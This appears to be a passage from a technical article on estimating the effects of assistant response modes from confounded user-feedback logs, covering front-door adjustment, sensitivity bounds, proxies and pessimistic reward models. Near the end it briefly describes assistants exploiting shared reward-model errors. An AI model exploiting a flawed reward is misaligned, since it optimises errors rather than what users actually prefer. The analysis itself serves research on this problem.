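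0.35 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 2.33 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.43 × 0.40 = 0.48

A provider is unusually well placed to use front-door adjustment because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so the provider can calculate the weights instead of estimating them. Fulcher and colleagues' more robust estimator also stays consistent if the mediator probabilities are right, even when the model of the ratings is wrong.

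With full texts, however, the weights become extreme. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens (words or parts of words), and the mode under evaluation would make each one only 5% more likely than the mode that wrote the answer. That answer's rating then gets a weight of 1.05^300, or about 2.3 million, and most of the other ratings count for almost nothing. The differences per token are likely to be much larger if the two modes run on quite different models.

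Labels keep the weights manageable only if there are few of them. Suppose a developer describes each answer by ten independent yes-or-no labels, and each is 70% likely to be "yes" in detailed mode and 30% likely in standard mode. Answers with ten "yes" labels make up 2.8% of detailed answers but only about 6 in a million standard ones. With one or two labels, overlap is not a problem, but whatever the labels leave out can affect the rating directly. A developer who judges modes therefore has to trade overlap against how fully the labels describe the answer. A developer who scores responses needs less, because the adjusted score g only requires comparing similar answers across modes. Where answers differ, g too depends on the statistical model.

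### Weaker criteria

Pearl's conditions are sufficient for the formula, but not all are necessary. Wu and Robeva prove that the formula also holds under two weaker requirements: no back-door path from the action to the mediator is open, and no path leading out of the action to the outcome is open once the analyst fixes the mediator.

In one of their examples, two variables share a hidden cause and both affect the outcome. This violates Pearl's third condition because the action doesn't block the path through the hidden cause, but the front-door formula is still correct if the analyst treats the two variables together as the mediator. For an assistant, the variables could be whether an answer includes a worked example and how long the answer is, since both depend on the same random choices during writing. A developer who labels both in the log can therefore use the formula.

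The other candidates still don't qualify under the weaker criterion. Wu and Robeva prove that the formula can fail if the action affects the outcome directly, if the outcome affects the mediator, or if a hidden variable affects both mediator and outcome. Brand loyalty, reading time and copying each have at least one of these problems. The theorems also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, so they don't relax the overlap requirement.

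Proximal versions of the front-door criterion allow hidden confounding of the mediator, provided the log contains informative proxies for the confounder. For reading time, the hidden confounder might be patience, and how fast the user read earlier answers could be a proxy. This is the most promising repair for behavioural mediators, but it suits stable traits such as patience better than a purpose that changes with each conversation. A developer would also have to defend the choice of proxies, which is another causal assumption.

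### Chains of thought as mediators

*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies front-door adjustment within a language model. The mediator is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The action is the question, the outcome is the answer, and the hidden confounder is the model's internal bias. The method samples several chains, groups similar ones, and generates more chains with altered versions of the background documents. It then chooses the answer with the highest estimated causal effect.

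In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to give an actress's middle name. Three of its five chains led to the wrong name, so a majority vote would have failed, but the method picked the right one. Zhao and colleagues report that the method achieved better accuracy than other prompting methods on several benchmarks. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in recognising unstated feelings, as in the complaint that a wait was endless.

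These gains are evidence that weighing sampled reasoning can beat counting votes. They are not good evidence that front-door adjustment removed a hidden bias, because the methods change the part of the formula that would do so. Zhao and colleagues argue that the question is fixed, and therefore drop the sum over other possible questions a′. If we leave the background documents aside, what remains is:

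Σ_m P(m | a) P(r | a, m) = P(r | a)

This is the ordinary association between action and outcome. For the detailed mode in the compound-interest example, it gives 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.63, which is the raw rate from the log, while the true value is 0.48. If the documents are included, the shortened formula is back-door adjustment for them. Ren and colleagues also consider the standard criterion inapplicable to a fixed query, and they use a variant of the formula.

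The conditions are doubtful here too. A model can use the question directly while it writes the answer, bypassing the reasoning, and the same internal bias may affect both the reasoning and the answer. The benchmarks compare answers with known labels, so they don't test the method on user ratings.

### Real logs

No published study appears to have applied the front-door formula to a reward model trained on a real assistant's logs. The closest work on reward models is probably *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), which corrects a model that scores reasoning steps. It uses back-door adjustment for a recognisable feature of the reasoning, averaging the scores as if the feature were present half the time.

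The closest use of real logs is *ALM-MTA* (2026), which applies front-door adjustment to large-scale recommender logs to estimate how much each item a user saw contributed to a later outcome. Its mediator is a learned proxy rather than a recorded event. Part of the training is designed to keep information about the outcome from leaking into the proxy, because such a leak would cause the same error as a reading time that depends on the user's opinion. The paper assumes a causal graph that meets Pearl's conditions, so its results depend on whether a learned proxy can meet them.

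A provider could test the method on its own logs by estimating the effect of a mode with the front-door formula, then assigning the mode at random to a small share of users and comparing the results. Using the mediator would also reduce the number of users this experiment needs. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (Abouei, Shahverdikondori and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that tries actions whose rewards depend only on an observed intermediate step. The learner can pool the rewards that follow the same intermediate step, whichever action led to it, so it needs fewer trials to find the best action.

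In the compound-interest example, a plain randomised comparison would need about 2,450 ratings in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect. If the company learned from reruns how often each mode produces a worked example, and pooled the ratings of similar answers across modes, about 390 in each would be enough. Random assignment would prevent users' intent from confounding the comparison, but the smaller sample would be enough only if the mode affects ratings solely through the worked example.

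## What pessimism corrects and what it leaves biased

When a log contains no valid mediator, the usual form of pessimism is not enough to prevent bad decisions. It chooses the action with the highest lower bound, which allows only for error from a limited sample. Allowing for the error caused by hidden intent requires a different and much wider margin.

### Sampling error and confounding bias

An estimated approval rate can differ from the true one for two reasons:

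estimate − true value = sampling error + confounding bias

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Confounding bias is the gap between the rate in an unlimited log and the rate under intervention, so more data of the same kind does not change it.

In the compound-interest example, where A is the mode, the raw approval rates are 0.63 for the detailed mode and 0.37 for the standard one, while the true values are 0.48 and 0.52. With 5,000 ratings of each mode, the usual margin is the same for both:

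1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 5,000) ≈ 0.013

The lower bounds are therefore about 0.617 and 0.357, so ordinary pessimism picks the detailed mode, which is worse. With 500,000 ratings of each mode, the bounds rise to 0.629 and 0.369, and the company becomes more confident in the wrong choice. With only ten ratings of each, the standard mode would have the higher observed rate about 8% of the time, so the company would occasionally choose the better mode by chance.

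PESCAL avoids this error only if its mediator is valid. In the earlier variant where unlogged intent shifts the share of worked examples by 30 points, the front-door estimate wrongly favours the detailed mode by 0.026. If the two modes have equal numbers of cases, PESCAL's margins are the same for both, so it also picks the detailed mode.

Ordinary pessimism is enough when nothing hidden affected the choice of action. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) assumes that the analyst knows the probability of every logged action, for example because a system chose actions at random and recorded the probabilities. The method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes, so a developer can guard against the worst outcomes instead of maximising the average. Where the log has no cases for a policy, the method can substitute the worst outcome. This penalty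 accounts for missing data but would not correct the bias in a log where users picked their own mode for unrecorded reasons.

### Bounds that allow for any confounding

A stronger kind of pessimism puts bounds on the confounding itself. To know how everyone would rate the detailed mode, the company needs the approval rate of the half who chose it and of the half who didn't. The log gives the first rate, 0.63. Without assumptions about intent, the second could be anything from 0 to 1, so the value of the mode lies between these limits:

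Lowest: 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.315

Highest: 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.815

The same calculation for the standard mode gives bounds of 0.185 and 0.685. Both true values lie inside their intervals, yet a rule that maximises the worst case still picks the detailed mode, because its lower bound of 0.315 is higher than 0.185.

The rule does choose the mode with the higher guaranteed approval. Apart from sampling error, the detailed mode will get at least 31.5% approval whatever users intend, compared with 18.5% for the standard mode. The choice also limits the possible loss. Imposing the detailed mode loses at most 0.685 − 0.315 = 0.37 relative to the standard mode, while imposing the standard mode could lose up to 0.815 − 0.185 = 0.63. The actual loss from the rule's choice is 0.04.

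These bounds can't show which of two modes is better, because the range of possible differences (here −0.37 to 0.63) always has a width of 1 and includes zero. The lower bound for a mode is the share of all conversations in which the user chose that mode and approved, so it also favours popular modes. This is a serious limitation for a reward model. Any particular text makes up almost none of the responses to its prompt, so the lower bound for nearly every response would be close to zero.

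A company could instead maximise the worst-case gain over its current policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that this rule and the worst-case rule above coincide if there is no hidden confounding. They differ in the example. If the standard mode is the default, switching to the detailed mode has a worst-case gain of −0.37 and keeping the default has a gain of 0, so the company keeps the standard mode. This choice is correct, but the rule would also keep the detailed mode if that were the default.

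### Limiting the strength of hidden intent

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, consider bounds without assumptions highly conservative. They narrow these bounds with a sensitivity model, which uses a number Γ to limit how strongly hidden variables can affect the choice of action. The true odds that a given user chose an action may be up to Γ times higher or lower than the odds estimated from the recorded data. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and an infinite Γ means no limit.

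Their algorithm starts from inverse-propensity weights. If e is the propensity estimated from recorded variables, the usual weight is 1/e, and the correct weight lies between these values:

1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

With e = 0.5 and Γ = 2, a case that would normally count twice may count between 1.5 and 3 times. For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the weights within these ranges that are least favourable to it compared with a baseline. It then chooses the policy that does best under its own worst-case weights.

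For yes-or-no ratings, the limit means that a mode's approval and disapproval rates can each differ by at most a factor of Γ between users who chose the mode and users who didn't. In the example, 37% of those who chose the detailed mode disapproved of it. With Γ = 1.5, between 24.7% and 55.5% of the other users would disapprove, which puts the mode's value between 0.538 and 0.692.

| Γ | Value of detailed mode | Value of standard mode | Worst-case gain from switching to detailed |
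|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | +0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0.538 to 0.692 | 0.308 to 0.463 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 0.473 to 0.723 | 0.278 to 0.528 | −0.055 |
| 4 | 0.394 to 0.769 | 0.231 to 0.606 | −0.213 |
| No limit | 0.315 to 0.815 | 0.185 to 0.685 | −0.37 |

Users who are studying choose the detailed mode with odds of 4 to 1, the rest with odds of 1 to 4, and users as a whole with even odds, so Γ = 4 is enough to cover the confounding here. But Kallus and Zhou use Γ to limit how far the choice depends on the rating a user would give, which intent only partly determines, so a Γ of about 1.9 is enough. A company that set Γ at 1.5 would conclude that the detailed mode is certainly better, and switching to it would lower approval by 4 points.

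Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough and the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline apart from an error that vanishes as data accumulate. The bounds stay wide however large the log is. An analyst can't determine the correct Γ from the log, but can measure how much a recorded variable, such as the topic of the prompt, changes the odds of each choice, and then judge whether the hidden variables could matter more. That judgement is difficult for intent, which may be the main reason for choosing a mode.

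Kallus and Zhou's main case study uses hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the treatment arm of the parallel randomised trial early because heart disease was dangerously more common in it. They built partly synthetic data from the two studies, learned treatment policies from the confounded part and tested them against the trial. Conventional methods caused harm, while the robust method could improve on the baseline. Kallus and Zhou also mention a commercial example closer to user ratings. Observational studies that ignored customers' intent and loyalty had made eBay's search advertisements look effective, and a randomised trial corrected that impression.

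### When unlimited data are not enough

No method can always find a mode's value from the log alone, because different causes can produce the same log. In the compound-interest example, intent explains why the detailed mode gets 30 points more approval for answers of the same kind, and the mode's value is 0.48. If intent had no effect and users simply liked the mode that much more, the log of modes, worked examples and ratings would be identical, but the value would be 0.63.

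Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove a similar result for sequences of H decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. They construct two worlds that produce identical data but in which the same policy's values differ by 2εH, where ε measures how strongly the logged decisions depend on the hidden variable. With ε = 0.05 and ten decisions, the values differ by 1 out of a possible 10. With ε close to its maximum of one half, they differ by almost the whole range.

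If the analyst sets a limit Γ and the hidden variable is redrawn at each step, Kausik and colleagues can still estimate a lower bound that converges as the data grow. For Γ = 1 + ε, the gap between this bound and the true value is at most proportional to εH², so the guarantee weakens quickly as conversations get longer.

A hidden variable that persists from step to step is harder to deal with. Kausik and colleagues show that a standard method for evaluating policies can then be wrong by an amount proportional to H, even if the logged decisions ignored the hidden variable. But if the variable stays the same throughout a sequence, their method can group sequences by how they unfold and, under suitable conditions, estimate policy values consistently. A user with one purpose for a whole conversation resembles this case. However, the paper assumes that hidden variables affect what happens next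 and not the reward itself, whereas a user's purpose directly affects whether they give a thumbs-up.

In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the methods for constant hidden variables clearly outperformed methods that ignored the confounding. In a simple grid world, the new method for changing hidden variables gave tighter lower bounds than earlier methods.

### Hidden information in games and robots

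The worst-case calculation can also train neural networks. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the deep Q-network, a well-known algorithm that learned to play Atari games from the screen. For a single decision, their lower bound is the one used above for the two modes:

P(a) × observed average reward + (1 − P(a)) × lowest possible reward

For a sequence, the algorithm also assumes that a different action would have led to the worst possible next state, which it approximates with the sampled state that has the lowest estimated value. The penalty accounts for confounding directly and requires no limit Γ, because it allows for any effect the hidden variable might have.

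In Pong, the demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner could not see the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so these shots looked better in the data than they were. Standard deep Q-networks trained on these data never learned to play effectively. Across twelve games, the new algorithm consistently outperformed the standard one wherever the learner lacked information that the demonstrator had used.

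The demonstrator in Pong was an expert, which probably helped, because the lower bound favours actions that are common in the data and an expert's common actions tend to be good. Users who choose a mode, by contrast, are not experts on which mode would suit everyone else.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the approach to simulated robots with continuous movements, but they use upper bounds, assuming the best possible outcome for actions the demonstrator did not take. The resulting values become extra rewards, in a form that does not change which policy is best. These rewards guide a robot while it practises, so the method suits a developer who can experiment.

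In one test, a hopping robot had to learn without sensing the angle of its thigh joint, although the recorded demonstrations had used it. A standard learner without this information performed less than half as well as one with full information. Across several such tasks, the new method consistently outperformed both training without extra rewards and training with extra rewards from conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic algorithm that PESCAL also outperformed. Juliani and colleagues note that conservative Q-learning addresses poor coverage, which is a separate issue from hidden confounding, and that the values it learns cannot account for confounding.

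### Instruments, proxies and several sources of data

Other methods also identify the effect first and then apply pessimism, as PESCAL does, but they replace the mediator with something else. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses an instrument at each step. An assistant company could create one by randomly choosing which mode is preselected when a user opens the app. The instrument must be independent of hidden intent and must affect ratings and later turns only through the mode the user ends up with. Fu and colleagues also assume that confounding is memoryless, as Shi and colleagues did. Only the instrument corrects for confounding. Pessimism compensates for limited coverage, and one version requires the log to cover only the best policy.

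*Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents P3O, an algorithm that uses past and current observations as proxies for a hidden state, meaning recorded variables that reflect it. P3O estimates a bridge function, a function of recorded variables that stands in for the hidden state's effect on the reward.

The compound-interest example shows how this works. Suppose 90% of users who are studying and 30% of the others mention a course in their messages. For the detailed mode, a suitable bridge function is 0.813 for users who mention one and −0.02 for users who don't:

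Studying: 0.9 × 0.813 + 0.1 × (−0.02) ≈ 0.73

Not studying: 0.3 × 0.813 + 0.7 × (−0.02) ≈ 0.23

These are the true approval rates of the detailed mode in the two groups. Since 60% of users mention a course, the overall average is 0.6 × 0.813 + 0.4 × (−0.02) ≈ 0.48, the correct value. The company can't see who is studying, so it needs a second proxy to find the two numbers. If equal shares of both groups mentioned a course, no bridge function would exist. P3O's pessimism allows for errors in estimating the bridge functions when the log covers some policies poorly, but it does not correct for proxies that reflect intent too weakly.

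*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines several datasets when none is sufficient alone. One might contain an instrument and another might contain useful proxies. The main additional assumption is that certain causal relationships are the same in the source data and in the setting where the policy will be used. A company might combine logs from its website and its phone app if users with the same intent rate answers the same way in both. Here too, pessimism comes after identification and accounts only for statistical uncertainty.

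### The choice of candidate policies

Even a careful pessimistic rule can depend heavily on which policies it compares. In *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection*, Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested a proxy method on simulated data, using a proxy they had deliberately made too weak to identify the effect. They compared two selection rules using the same estimates for the same six policies. One rule chose the policy with the highest estimate, and the other chose the one with the highest penalised score.

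| Logged sequences | Regret, highest estimate | Regret, pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| 8,000 | 0.023 | 0.122 |
| 32,000 | 0.000 | 0.171 |
| 128,000 | 0.000 | 0.180 |

In all 20 runs with the most data, the pessimistic rule selected the candidate that acts completely at random. When Sayah Varg and colleagues added a seventh candidate that imitated the logged behaviour, the rule's regret fell from 0.181 to 0.036. In five new environments, the same addition reduced average regret from 0.261 to 0.040.

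The logged behaviour was good in these environments because the logging policy usually took the more rewarding action. When the researchers swapped the rewards of the two actions, adding the imitator increased the average regret from 0.137 to 0.269. Including the current assistant among the candidates therefore protects a company only if that assistant is reasonably good.

Regret may have risen because the penalty included parts of the estimate that the data never determine. Such a penalty responds to a failure of identification, but it can still rank policies wrongly. Sayah Varg and colleagues give an example in which both lower bounds are valid, but a policy with a true value of 0.8 and a lower bound of 0.1 would lose to one with a true value of 0.3 and a lower bound of 0.2.

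Bounding the difference in value between two policies can show which is better even when their separate intervals overlap. If one policy is worth 2 + u and another is worth u, where u is unknown but lies between −10 and 10, their intervals overlap almost completely. But the first policy is always better by 2, so a bound on the difference would distinguish them.

The experiment is a case study and does not refute the theory, because it violated the theory's conditions and its penalised scores were not guaranteed to be lower bounds. Another test using real outcomes from a stroke trial found no clear benefit from pessimism.

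### Pessimistic reward models

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) introduced pessimism to the theory of reward models. It studies a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For any number of comparisons, there are cases where the policy that maximises the ordinary estimate falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy. With a penalty on responses poorly represented in the data, and under a coverage condition, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for n comparisons, apart from a term for the confidence level. The proof assumes that preferences depend only on the prompt and the responses. Hidden intent that affects both the responses and the preferences would violate this assumption, and more comparisons would then shrink the margin of error around a biased estimate.

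More recent methods apply the idea to neural networks. PET, introduced by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first trains a reward model as usual and then fine-tunes it to minimise:

(average score of its favourite responses − average score of reference responses) + β × prediction error on the preference data

The first term lowers the scores of the highest-scoring responses among several that an assistant writes. The second, weighted by β, keeps the model consistent with the data. On a summarisation task, choosing responses with the fine-tuned model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

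The second term also preserves bias from confounding. If worked examples consistently get better feedback because generous users receive more of them, a reward model that stopped favouring them would predict the data less well. PET can lower scores only where the data leave the reward uncertain.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise responses that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and the penalty is proportional to its prediction error:

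cautious score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

In the main test, a language model wrote 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, and the answer with the highest reward model score was correct 71.5% of the time. The cautious score, which combines the reward with a penalty for odd answers, raised this to 81.1%. Choosing the answer with the lowest penalty achieved 80.3%. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning problems, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the cautious score and 1.7% for the reward model. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding odd answers, which are often wrong in mathematics.

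This penalty does not respond to confounding either. In the compound-interest example, half of all answers contain a worked example, so such answers are typical and would receive little penalty, even though the reward model wrongly favours them.

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that an assistant trained on the average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, provided the models' errors are unbiased. If the models share errors, the assistant still exploits those errors. Confounding causes a shared error when all the models learn from the same log. Ten reward models trained on the compound-interest data would all favour worked examples by about 0.02, although the true effect is −0.10. Because the models would agree, a penalty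 on disagreement would be close to zero.

Another common safeguard is to penalise the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal trained assistant gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from errors in the reward can grow exponentially as λ falls. In the example, half of the original answers contain a worked example:

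| Strength of penalty (λ) | Share with a worked example, confounded reward | Share with a worked example, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 88% | Almost 0% |

A strong penalty keeps the assistant closer to where it started, but the confounded reward moves it in the wrong direction at either strength.

None of these reward-model methods has a penalty that grows with the possible strength of hidden intent. A developer could add one for broad features by calculating how large Γ must be before they can no longer tell from the log whether a feature raises approval. This threshold is about 1.7 for the 26-point advantage of the detailed mode. It is only about 1.04 for the 2-point advantage of worked examples, so even very weak confounding could account for that advantage. A reward model that ignored preferences this fragile would not have learned to favour worked examples,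 but it would not have learned that they lower approval either.
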